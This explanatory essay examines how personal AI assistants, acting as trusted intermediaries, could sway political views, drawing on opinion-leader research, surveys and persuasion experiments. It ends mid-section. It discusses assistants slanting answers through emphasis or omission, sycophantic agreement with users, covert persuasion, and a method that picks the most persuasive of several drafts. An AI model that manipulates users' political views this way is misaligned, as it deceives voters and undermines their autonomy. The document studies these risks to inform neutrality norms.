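# Personal AI assistants as trusted political intermediaries: how much they could influence views, and how to set and test norms for their neutrality

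## What a trusted political intermediary is

A personal AI assistant is a chatbot or agent that one person uses repeatedly for many tasks, often with memory of earlier conversations. It acts as a political intermediary when it selects, explains or weighs political information for that person. Newspapers, parties, trade unions, churches and well-informed friends have long done the same. An intermediary is trusted when people act on the information it provides without checking most of it. The worry about assistants in this role is slant, a tendency for answers to favour one political side through stance, emphasis, omission, tone or choice of sources. The usual remedy is a neutrality norm, a rule for how an assistant should treat competing political views and the people who hold them.

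A hypothetical bookkeeper has used the same AI assistant for two years. It drafts her letters to clients, and last spring it explained a blood test well enough that she knew what to ask her doctor. In October she finds a measure on her ballot that would let the county borrow $300 million to rebuild a public hospital, and she asks the assistant what the measure would do. An accurate answer could open with the number of new beds or with the extra $90 a year on a typical property tax bill. It could mention that the nurses' union wrote the measure, or leave that out. It could stop at the legal text or add that hospital bonds in other counties ran over budget. She reads perhaps 200 words and doesn't open the official voter pamphlet, because the assistant's earlier answers served her well. The choice of what came first may have affected her vote, even though nobody set out to persuade her.

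The habits in this example are common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026. Among employed adults, 38% used them for tasks at work, and 20% of all adults used them for medical advice. By October, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who asked AI to research their ballots and even to choose for them.

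### Opinion leaders and the two-step flow

Research on the well-informed friend began with the American presidential election of 1940. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet wanted to know how radio and newspapers changed votes, so they interviewed a panel of 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, about once a month from May to November. They interviewed comparison groups less often to check whether repeated questioning changed people's answers. Their book, *The People's Choice* (1944), reported much less change than they had expected. About half the panel already knew in May how they would vote. The campaign mostly strengthened existing loyalties or revived dormant ones, and only about 8% of the panel switched from one party's candidate to the other's.

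Conversation mattered more than the researchers had planned for. On an average day, more people reported talking about the election than hearing a speech or reading an editorial about it. People who decided late or changed their minds were more likely than others to name another person as an influence. To find out who influenced others, the researchers asked respondents whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of a political idea and whether anyone had recently asked them for political advice. They classed the 21% who said yes to either question as opinion leaders, meaning people whom others trust and consult on public affairs, and who pass on and interpret what they read and hear in the media. Every occupational group had opinion leaders, and they followed the campaign in print and on the radio more closely than others did. These findings led to the two-step flow hypothesis, which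 holds that media influence reaches most people through opinion leaders.

The study also gave reasons why a neighbour might persuade someone when a newspaper could not. Politics comes up in passing, so the listener is not on guard. The neighbour can change his approach when he meets resistance. Agreeing with him brings an immediate social reward. The listener trusts someone she knows, and he may even get her to vote without changing her mind on any issue. These explanations were interpretations after the fact, since the study had measured leadership by how people described themselves and had not traced who influenced whom.

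Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to fill that gap in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews in 1945 with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers asked the women about recent changes of mind on household purchases, fashion, films and public affairs. When a woman named someone who had influenced her, the team tried to find that person and confirm that the conversation had happened. Leaders mostly resembled the people they advised. Leadership was also specialised, so a woman whom others consulted about clothes was not especially likely to be consulted about politics. On public affairs, the advisers tended to have more education and higher social status, and many were men in the woman's own family.

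Katz then reviewed the evidence in a 1957 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, adding a study of the 1948 election in Elmira, New York, and one on how doctors took up a new drug. He concluded that personal influence depended on who a person is (the values they embody), what they know, and whom they know. Opinion leaders used the media more than others did, but much of the influence on them also came from other people, so the chain of influence often had more than two links. Doctors usually first heard of the drug from its makers, then relied on colleagues to judge whether it was any good. An AI assistant can fill both roles in a single reply, supplying information and assuring the user that it is sound.

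### What later researchers disputed

Much political talk involves no opinion leader. In a 1965 article, Verling Troldahl and Robert Van Dam found that most of the people they interviewed in Detroit had neither given nor sought an opinion on the major news topics of the day. Those who gave opinions were much like those who asked for them in media use and knowledge of the news. This suggests that people trade views as equals, and that the informed pass little on to the uninformed. Studies of how news spreads also found that most people learn of big events directly from the media, so the second step, from opinion leaders to others, where it exists, conveys interpretation more than information.

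In a 1978 essay on media sociology, Todd Gitlin objected to the Decatur study's whole way of measuring influence. The Decatur team counted short-term changes of mind that a respondent could remember and attribute to someone. Gitlin argued that this leaves out the power to decide which issues people think about and the power to keep opinions as they are. He also noted that, by the study's own numbers, 58% of the recorded changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the respondent could remember. And he objected to treating the choice of a political position like the choice of a breakfast cereal, a framing he connected with the study's commercial sponsorship.

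Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim argued in 2006 that the two-step flow had described a society of dense local groups and was giving way to a "one-step flow". People belonged to fewer groups, they said, and campaigns had enough consumer data to do the tailoring that once needed a neighbour, sending each household a message already fitted to its existing views.

An assistant fits none of these accounts exactly but comes closest to the one-step flow, because it joins the source and the interpreter in one tailored message. Unlike the recipient of a campaign mailing, though, the user starts the conversation and picks the subject. The exchange is also less equal than the Detroit conversations. The bookkeeper can push back, and the assistant may revise its answer for her, but she has no lasting effect on what it will tell her neighbour. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*,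 places chatbots in this lineage as a new kind of interlocutor, whose answers users rely on as a shortcut in place of detailed political knowledge. Gitlin's criticism needs the least change to apply to assistants. An experiment that measures attitudes before and after one conversation will not detect the influence of an assistant that, over months, mentions the cost of public programmes more readily than their benefits.

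### How an assistant differs from a well-informed friend

Katz's account of influence offers a way to compare assistants with opinion leaders, beginning with who the adviser is. The opinion leaders of Erie County and Decatur drew much of their standing from being like the people they advised. They belonged to the same families, workplaces and churches, so a listener could assume that they wanted roughly what she wanted. An assistant belongs to no such group, but it can adopt the values a user supplies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Anthropic's assistant Claude about the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, since she wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two places. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member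 of the City Council. The values they shared in that exchange came from her. This makes the advice more useful to her, but it also creates a risk of sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user in order to please her.

An assistant starts with an advantage in perceived expertise that no one in Decatur had. Opinion leaders there were influential only within their own subjects, whereas an assistant that has been right about spreadsheets and blood tests may get credit for competence in general. Among chatbot users in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 58% said that chatbots helped how informed they were, and 10% said that chatbots hurt it. But this credit probably doesn't carry over fully to politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, found that 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for, including 38% who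 were completely uncomfortable. People are probably less resistant to asking what a ballot measure would do, because that feels more like asking about a blood test than asking whom to vote for.

Trust in assistants' answers also coexists with distrust of the companies behind them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. Trust in a friend is hard to separate from trust in the friend's advice, but a user can find an assistant reliable every day and still distrust its maker. Gottfried and colleagues did not ask how people resolve that conflict when deciding how to vote. Among adults who do not use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of the information as a major reason, so users are already the more trusting part of the public.

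An assistant is much easier to reach than a well-informed friend. About a quarter of US adults use a chatbot at least once a day, which is more often than most people see their best-informed friend. It answers at midnight before an election, and people don't need to feel foolish for asking it what a county assessor does. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, counts this as a democratic gain, because older voting aids mostly attract people who already have more education and interest in politics. De León, Votta and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam point out that many Dutch voters turn to voting aids only days before they vote, when little time remains to check an answer with anyone else.

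An assistant's information about the bookkeeper comes from what she has typed, which may include things that none of her friends know even after years of shared life, such as her debts or her diagnosis. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by researchers at Princeton, reports that ChatGPT's memory system combines earlier conversations to tailor later replies, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory switched off, models often still have access to the user's full name, approximate location and patterns of use. Audits are needed to measure how much this changes political answers. The bookkeeper knows how her friend votes and can discount his advice accordingly, but she has no such record for the assistant.

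A friend who misleads her about the hospital bond will also have to face her, and everyone else who heard him, after the tax bill arrives. An assistant has no standing in the community to lose. Its developer answers to customers, investors, courts and regulators, but only at a distance, and they are unlikely to learn of a slanted sentence in a private conversation. The developer's commercial interests may also conflict with the user's. Erikson notes that OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and warns that sponsored political content could appear in answers.

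The largest difference is in how many people one source serves. In Erie County about one adult in five was an opinion leader, so each had only a handful of followers. In February 2026, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini, Google's assistant. Numbers like these change what happens to slant when it is added up over an electorate. Suppose that 400 opinion leaders each move an equal circle of followers 5 points on a 100-point scale, and that each is as likely to push left as right. Most of the pushes cancel. The typical size of the net movement is the individual push divided by the square root of the number of leaders:

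5 / √400 = 0.25 points.

If all those followers consult one assistant that pushes everyone 5 points the same way, the net movement is 5 points, twenty times as much. Real leaders cluster by place and party rather than choosing sides at random, so their effects cancel less than this calculation assumes. An assistant's answers also vary from user to user, which reduces its combined effect. The calculation still shows why a slant too small to matter in a friend may deserve attention in an assistant with tens of millions of users.

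### Who asks assistants about politics

Published estimates of how many American adults use AI for politics range from 8% to about 40%. The low figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares it with a 40% figure from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and attributes the gap to how the question is asked. Pew asked about chatbots and one particular election. A question about politics in general, about AI of any kind, or about future use captures far more people. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey in which the polling firm Change Research asked registered voters about their plans. The firm recruited them through online advertisements and text messages, which may favour people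 who spend more time online.

| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | US adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | US registered voters, May 2026 | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Algorithms+Elections Project, citing the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center | US adults | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |
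| Verasight | US adults, spring 2026 | Ever using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | up to 44% |
| de León and colleagues | Dutch citizens, October 2025 | Likely to ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% |
| Erikson | UK voters, before the May 2026 local elections | Open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote | 1 in 7 |
| Erikson | The same UK voters | Having already done so | nearly 5% |

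Much of such a gap can come from how a survey treats occasional use. In August 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how often they got news from chatbots. Two percent said often, 7% said sometimes and 16% said rarely, so the total is 9% without the last group and 25% with it. The 40% figure is hard to read as regular chatbot use, because only about half of adults use chatbots at all, and about four in five of them would have to have asked about an election. It is more plausible if it includes people who asked once, or people who read the AI summaries above search results, as 60% of adults do.

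The narrower figures are a better guide for estimating influence on votes. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com reports in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that, among that 8%, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, close to the British figure of nearly 5% who had used a chatbot to decide. However, the British figure comes by way of an opinion article, and the two elections were very different. The American subgroup had 427 people and a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 percentage points.

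In both countries with figures by age, younger people were more likely to use AI for political information or to expect to ask it for advice. Eleven percent of Americans under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. In the Netherlands, de León and colleagues found that 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 thought they were likely to ask AI for political advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. From their figure for all ages, they estimate that about 1.8 million people nationwide were likely to do so. They say the true number could be higher, because people tend to under-report behaviour they think others disapprove of. It could as easily be lower, because the survey measured intentions and many people who plan to look something up before an election never do.

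### What people ask for

Zu studied 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. These record what people typed, whereas surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. WildChat contains 3.2 million of the conversations and comes from free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to their release. LMSYS-Chat comes from a website where visitors compared models in 2023. ShareChat gathers conversations that users of several assistants made public through a link. After a first screen, two AI models classified each remaining user message as political or not. For political messages, they also labelled the topic, the purpose and any opinion the user expressed. On 3,000 messages that people had also labelled by hand, the main model's label for whether a message was political matched the human label 85% of the time.

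Political content appeared in 3.9% of the conversations. The definition was broad and covered courts, taxes, war and dealings with public agencies as well as parties and elections, and the model tended to label borderline messages political. The share was 3.3% in WildChat and 18.7% in ShareChat, which consists of conversations people thought worth sharing. The share also rose with conversation length, from 2.6% of single-question exchanges in WildChat to 12.4% of conversations with eleven or more user messages. Politics seems to come up more often when people are working through a problem than when they are looking up a fact.

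Most of these requests were practical. Users asked for information or an explanation in 64.7% of the political messages, for help with writing in 13.0%, and for a document to be summarised, translated or otherwise processed in 11.8%. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%. Elections and voting were the topic of only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, compared with about 18.7% each for policy and legislation and for government services. Major events can change this mix. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race, the share of American political conversations in which the user took a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear rise elsewhere.

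The bookkeeper's question about the hospital bond is therefore much more typical than a debate over which party deserves to govern, and a norm written only for debates would not cover most of what assistants do in politics. Although only 3.9% of conversations are political, someone who starts one conversation a day, with the average mix of subjects, would have about 14 political ones in a year.

Zu warns against reading the percentages as estimates for all users, since every collection comes from people who chose to use a public service or to share a link. WildChat's users came to a public website, so we can learn little from their records about someone who has confided in one assistant for two years. Such a person may well ask more personal political questions, or fewer if they worry about who else can read the answers. The study also coded only what users wrote, and did not measure whether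 the replies were slanted or whether anyone changed their mind.

### How researchers measure a change of view

Measuring a change of mind requires experiments. Suppose that 1,000 voters rate their support for the hospital bond from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the ratings are spread around that average. If it is 25 and the ratings form a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of voters fall between 25 and 75. Researchers show half the voters, chosen at random, an assistant's answer that opens with the new beds. The other half see an answer that opens with the tax bill. Afterwards, the first group averages 55 and the second 50. The effect is the 5-point difference, or 5/25 = 0.2 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

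A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. If everyone who rates the bond above 50 votes for it, a shift of 0.2 SD raises the yes vote from 50% to about 58%, which is a rise of 8 percentage points, or 16 percent of the original figure. The same shift adds less when opinion is already lopsided, only about 4 points for a measure that starts with 84% support. Many persuasion studies also use "percentage points" for movement on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, which is a different quantity. A 5-point change in average agreement does not necessarily mean that 5% of voters have changed their votes.

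The trial just described is a survey experiment, which randomly assigns participants to read or discuss something as part of a questionnaire. Such trials are cheap and precise, but everyone in them pays attention to the material, and most give their opinion minutes later. A field experiment is a randomised trial in people's ordinary surroundings. Researchers might give willing residents one of two versions of an assistant for the month before the vote and then ask all of them about the bond, similar to a trial others have run with social media creators. Most residents would never raise the subject with the assistant. If 8% did, and the answers moved their views by 5 points, the average shift across the whole group would be 0.4 points. The two experiments would then produce very different estimates for the same assistant giving the same answers.

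## Setting a benchmark from persuasion between people

An estimate of an assistant's influence is easier to judge when compared with how much people change one another's views. The most obvious evidence, that friends tend to vote alike, overstates this influence because people choose friends who already agree with them, and friends share workplaces and news sources that push their views the same way. Suppose a county splits evenly on the hospital bond, and 80% of pairs of friends agree about it only because like-minded people became friends. A survey would find support among 80% of people whose friend supports the bond and 20% of people whose friend opposes it, a gap of 60 percentage points even though no one changed a friend's view.

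Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan measured this kind of error in a 2009 article on how a mobile service spread among 27 million users of an instant-messaging network. Methods that ignored how similar friends are overstated friends' influence on each other by 300 to 700%. Field experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose at random who hears a message, so the two groups are alike on average beforehand.

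### Strangers who ask for a vote

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines the results of 40 field experiments on contact and advertising by American campaigns. It also reports nine new experiments with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Precise studies of personal contact had been scarce, and the new experiments increased the evidence on it more than tenfold. In both sets, the average effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Zero was also the best guess for television and online advertising, but there was less evidence on these.

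The older objection that opposing campaigns' efforts work but cancel each other out cannot explain these results. Each campaign contacted randomly chosen voters, and its opponent could not aim replies at them because it did not know who they were. Kalla and Broockman argue instead that by election day voters have already heard the information they care to retain, and that most of them choose by party label.

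The exceptions fit that explanation. Contact many months before an election often changed people's stated choices when researchers measured them immediately, but the change faded before election day. The same contact close to the election usually had no effect even at first. Campaigns also won votes when an opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding the voters who would mind. In a briefing for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman report that Working America gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations by using early experiments in one state to find persuadable voters than it would have by relying on polls, past experience and intuition.

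Contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where no party label guides the choice. The bookkeeper's hospital bond is one such measure, so an average effect of zero in presidential and congressional races is weak evidence of how open she is to persuasion on it. Kalla and Broockman also leave out the effects of candidates' positions and of news coverage. An assistant that answers questions about a candidate all year may be more like news coverage than a leaflet in the last week.

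### Strangers who listen

Deep canvassing is a longer doorstep conversation in which a canvasser and a voter exchange personal experiences without judging each other. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it in Miami in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). They first surveyed registered voters online, in what looked like an unrelated study. Chance then decided whether a canvasser would talk to each voter about transgender people or about recycling. The 56 canvassers reached 501 voters and spoke with them for about ten minutes. A typical deep canvassing conversation goes roughly as follows:

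1. The canvasser asks where the voter stands on an issue and why, and listens without objecting.
2. The canvasser asks whether the voter knows anyone the issue affects, and tells a story about someone it affects.
3. The voter describes a time when other people judged or mistreated them.
4. The two of them compare that experience with the experiences of the group under discussion.
5. The canvasser responds to any remaining concerns and asks again where the voter stands.

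Voters who had the conversation about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on a 0-to-100 scale than voters who had talked about recycling. The difference lasted at least three months. Support for an anti-discrimination law also rose, even after voters had seen arguments against it.

In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman tested which part of the canvassing method changes attitudes. Across three field experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the experiment on immigration, some canvassers used the full method and others used the same arguments without exchanging stories. The arguments alone had no effect. Conversations that included stories moved attitudes by 0.08 SD (2 points on a 0-to-100 scale with an SD of 25), and the effect lasted at least four months. The two experiments on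 transgender people found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 SD. In a 2021 article, the same researchers narrowed down which part of the method matters and found the clearest effects from hearing about the experiences of someone in the group being discussed.

The later figures are a safer guide than the Miami one because they come from far more people and places. They may not carry over to assistants, which can produce unlimited arguments but have no experiences of their own to exchange. An assistant can retell other people's experiences, though, and the 2021 result suggests that this could have an effect. These experiments all measured attitudes towards a group of people and related policies, so none of them shows that a ten-minute conversation changes which party someone votes for.

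### Turnout among people who know each other

The cleanest evidence on influence within close relationships is about whether people vote, not how they vote. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) reports two field experiments, in Denver and Minneapolis, before primary elections in 2002. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and urged whoever answered the door either to vote or to recycle. They spoke to only one person, so any effect on the other voter's turnout had to pass between the two. Turnout rose by roughly 10 percentage points among those who heard the appeal to vote and by roughly 6 points among the people they lived with, which means about 60% of the effect passed from one to the other.

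People who live together can remind each other to vote on election day and go to the polls together, which is easier than changing a partner's mind about a candidate. Influence among a wider circle of friends looks much weaker. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues tested a reminder to vote on 61 million Facebook users. Nearly all of them saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had already reported voting, about 600,000 saw it without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder.

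Bond and colleagues then checked public voting records for about 6 million of these users. The reminder with friends' pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the plain reminder had no detectable effect. For each close friend (one they interacted with often on Facebook) who had seen the version with pictures, users were also about 0.22 points more likely to vote, whatever they had seen themselves. Other friends made no detectable difference. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The larger figure comes from multiplying a very small effect by a very large number of friendships, so a small error in the effect would change it a great deal.

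Both experiments suggest that closeness matters, but a reminder to vote is nonpartisan. It would help one party only if it reached that party's supporters more often or worked better on them.

### A trusted source followed for months

None of these experiments involved a source that people returned to week after week. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, came closest with a field experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign. Creators are people who built their audiences by posting their own videos, and followers often feel that they know them personally. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They surveyed them in August 2024, again shortly before the election, and in January 2025. The sample leaned Democratic. Chance placed each person in one of five groups:

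- **Lifestyle creators.** These participants received recommendations for five creators who mostly covered subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities. A fellowship called the Better Internet Initiative paid the creators to add about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos on climate, democracy, the economy or health. The videos had a liberal message, and about 20% of everything these creators posted was political.
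- **Political creators.** The five recommended creators covered news and politics from a progressive and often partisan viewpoint, and 77% of their videos were political.
- **Placebo creators.** The five recommended creators had similar followings but made almost no political content.
- **Newsletter.** Participants received short summaries of the fellowship's policy messages by text and email every two weeks.
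- **Control.** Participants received nothing.

An algorithm matched the recommended creators to each person's interests. The researchers also randomly varied how strongly they encouraged people to watch. Some people received only the recommendations, while others could also earn $1 for each creator they followed. A third group could earn $20 every two weeks, nine times in all, by answering questions about the videos. The questions covered only non-political details, so participants did not learn any politics from the quizzes themselves. The main results are for this third group, which had about 360 people for each type of creator.

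Quiz-takers reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator between August and December, or roughly 60 in total. Among those who shared their YouTube histories, these videos made up about 6% of all they watched. Recommendations without quizzes raised viewing only about 30% as much. After the payments stopped, quiz-takers still watched several of the creators' videos a week. But in an earlier experiment by Broockman and Kalla, most Fox News viewers who had been paid to watch CNN soon returned to their old viewing habits.

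#### Knowledge and policy attitudes

The clearest effect was on political knowledge. Before the election, people in the control group answered 43% of questions about current politics correctly. Followers of political creators scored 19 percentage points higher, and followers of lifestyle creators scored 10 points higher. People in the placebo group also scored about 5 points higher, probably because they spent more time on social media during a campaign.

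The estimated effects on policy attitudes depend on the comparison group. Just before the election, followers of lifestyle creators were 0.15 SD more liberal than the placebo group, and followers of political creators were 0.12 SD more liberal. Compared with the control group, the differences were 0.05 and 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero, because the placebo group had become almost 0.1 SD more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suggest that extra time on social media exposed a liberal-leaning sample to material more conservative than its own views. The progressive videos seem mainly to have offset that shift.

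For an assistant, the comparison with the placebo group is more useful because both groups followed new creators, which isolates the effect of content. A neutrality norm governs the content of assistants' answers, not whether people use them. The 0.15 SD estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28, and it falls to 0.11 after adjustment for more of the participants' characteristics. By January, the differences in policy attitudes had disappeared.

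Donations did show an effect in January. The researchers asked each participant to divide $100 among liberal, conservative and non-political charities, and carried out 50 of these choices, selected at random. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause. The share was 13 points higher among followers of lifestyle creators and 8 points higher among followers of political creators. Compared with the placebo group, the differences were 7 and 3 points, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. After a correction for the large number of outcomes tested, the results for knowledge and donations held up best. The results for attitudes are more likely to include false positives.

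#### Vote choice and turnout

Followers of political creators were 6 percentage points more likely than the placebo group to report voting for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. The difference from the control group was about 3 points and only marginally significant. Lifestyle creators had no such effect. The researchers are cautious about the 6-point figure because they found no similar increase in Democratic votes for the House or Senate. In Senate races, followers of political creators were 8 points less likely than the placebo group to report voting Democratic. It is hard to see why the same videos would push votes in opposite directions on one ballot, so the Harris result is weak evidence of an effect on voting.

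Turnout did not change, either in participants' own reports or in the official voter records of those who let the researchers check. Protest and other political activity did not change either. The 2024 election already had very high turnout, which left less room for an increase.

#### Whether trust made the difference

If participants watched a typical mix of videos, followers of lifestyle creators would have seen about 12 political videos out of 60 or so, and followers of political creators about 46. Policy attitudes moved by similar amounts in both groups, so each political video from a lifestyle creator appears to have had more effect. Participants rated lifestyle creators about a quarter of a point more trustworthy than political ones on a five-point scale. Effects were larger among people who trusted their creators and felt connected to them.

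This is consistent with the idea that trust earned on other subjects carries over to politics, but doesn't prove it. Participants rated the creators after watching them, and being persuaded by a video may have made them trust its creator more. When the researchers predicted trust from characteristics measured beforehand, they found a similar but less precise pattern. Another check is to compare the lifestyle creators with the newsletter, which carried similar messages without a familiar face. The newsletter had practically no effect on policy attitudes before the election, but the difference between its effect and that of the lifestyle creators was too small to distinguish from zero. The lifestyle creators had a clearly larger effect on donations than the newsletter did.

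Some of the researchers manage the Better Internet Initiative and helped design the experiment, but they had no access to the data. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since 73% named the effect of creators on political attitudes as one purpose of the study. But the policy views of lifestyle creators' followers moved about as far, even though these followers perceived no liberal shift in what they watched.

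### Choosing a benchmark for an assistant

The table shows these results alongside those of the CNN experiment, which Chmel and colleagues use as a comparison. In that experiment, Fox News viewers watched CNN for almost six hours a week over four weeks in 2020.

| Source of influence | Outcome | Effect | Time of measurement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign workers and advertising | Candidate choice in general elections | Zero on average | Election day | Kalla and Broockman |
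| Canvassers who exchange stories | Attitudes towards immigrants and immigration policy | 0.08 SD | At least four months later | Kalla and Broockman, 2020 |
| Canvassers who exchange stories | Warmth towards transgender people | About 10 points out of 100 | Three months later | Broockman and Kalla, 2016 |
| Someone in the same household | Turnout | About 6 percentage points | Next election | Nickerson |
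| A close friend on Facebook | Turnout | 0.22 percentage points per friend | Same day | Bond and colleagues |
| CNN in place of Fox News | Issue attitudes and ratings of candidates | 0.05 to 0.07 SD | After four weeks | Chmel and colleagues, citing Broockman and Kalla |
| Lifestyle creators, against placebo | Policy attitudes | 0.15 SD | Just before the election | Chmel and colleagues |
| Lifestyle creators, against placebo | Policy attitudes | About zero | January | Chmel and colleagues |
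| Political creators, against placebo | Reported vote for president | 6 percentage points, not matched in other races | January | Chmel and colleagues |
| Creators of either political type | Turnout | None detected | Election day | Chmel and colleagues |

Lifestyle creators are the best match for a personal assistant. People turn to both mainly for things other than politics, come to trust them on those subjects, and encounter politics only occasionally. The amounts of political material are also not far apart. A daily assistant user who has about 14 political conversations a year would have about five over the experiment's four and a half months, compared with about 12 political videos.

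A reasonable benchmark for policy attitudes is 0.1 SD, a little below the estimate for lifestyle creators, because that estimate is imprecise and deep canvassing and CNN had smaller effects. Among people who rely on an assistant with a consistent slant, a shift of 0.1 SD would raise support for a ballot measure from 50% to about 54%, if everyone voted according to their rating of it. For a general election between candidates with party labels, the benchmark should be close to zero, since the Harris result is too inconsistent to outweigh 49 experiments. The experiments on households and Facebook friends measured only whether people voted, so they are the wrong guide to the effects of slant.

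The comparison with creators is imperfect, and some of the differences suggest that an assistant would have less influence. The fellowship's videos were meant to convey a liberal message, whereas an assistant's slant may be only the order of two facts or one missing objection. Creators have faces, life stories and a manner that followers grow fond of. They also raise political subjects unprompted, while an assistant mostly discusses them when asked.

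Other differences suggest that assistants could have more influence than creators. Participants had known their creators for less than five months and watched partly because they were paid, whereas people choose their own assistant and may use it for years. An assistant can also answer the particular doubt that keeps a user undecided, while a creator makes one video for everyone. Followers can see what a creator tells the rest of the audience and read objections in the comments, but the bookkeeper sees only her own conversation.

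## Measuring what conversations with AI do to political views

The 0.1 SD benchmark describes people who followed a creator for months. Most experiments on AI instead measure the effect of a single conversation in which the model is instructed to change the participant's mind. This is overt persuasion, where the assistant argues openly. An assistant could also persuade covertly, by arguing for a position while helping with something else and not telling the user. Overt conversations move views a great deal, at least for a while, but the one long trial of covert persuasion found almost no movement.

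### Conversations designed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model, and rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a fixed position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterward, their agreement was about 9.4 points higher than that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On a scale with an SD of 25, that would be almost 0.4 SD, or four times the benchmark.

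The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different post-training differed by 3.5 points. The team's own best method used a second model to choose each reply from at least 12 drafts, picking the one it predicted would move the user most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Models moved views by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when their instructions stressed facts and evidence.

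Personalisation, which means tailoring answers to known or inferred facts about the user, added only 0.4 points on average. But in these experiments the model had at most a few demographic and political facts about the participant and what they had just written about the issue. The bookkeeper's assistant has two years of her conversations, and nobody has tested how much a history like that adds.

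In one study, a conversation moved views 41 to 52% further than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction gained much over a single generic message. Both studies found that tailoring adds little, but they differ on interaction. The first study is stronger evidence on interaction because it was larger, and a smaller sample could easily miss a gain of only about 3 points.

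#### Candidates and ballot measures

Hause Lin and colleagues applied the same approach to elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). They assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, the American conversations lasted about six minutes and moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The models were particularly effective with people who supported the other candidate, such as Trump supporters who talked with a model that favoured Harris. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points. The team also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

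A smaller effect in an American presidential race is consistent with the campaign experiments, though even 4 points seems large compared with the average effect of zero in those experiments. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough because a voter who rates Harris 4 points higher may still vote for Trump.

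#### Advertisements and expert persuaders

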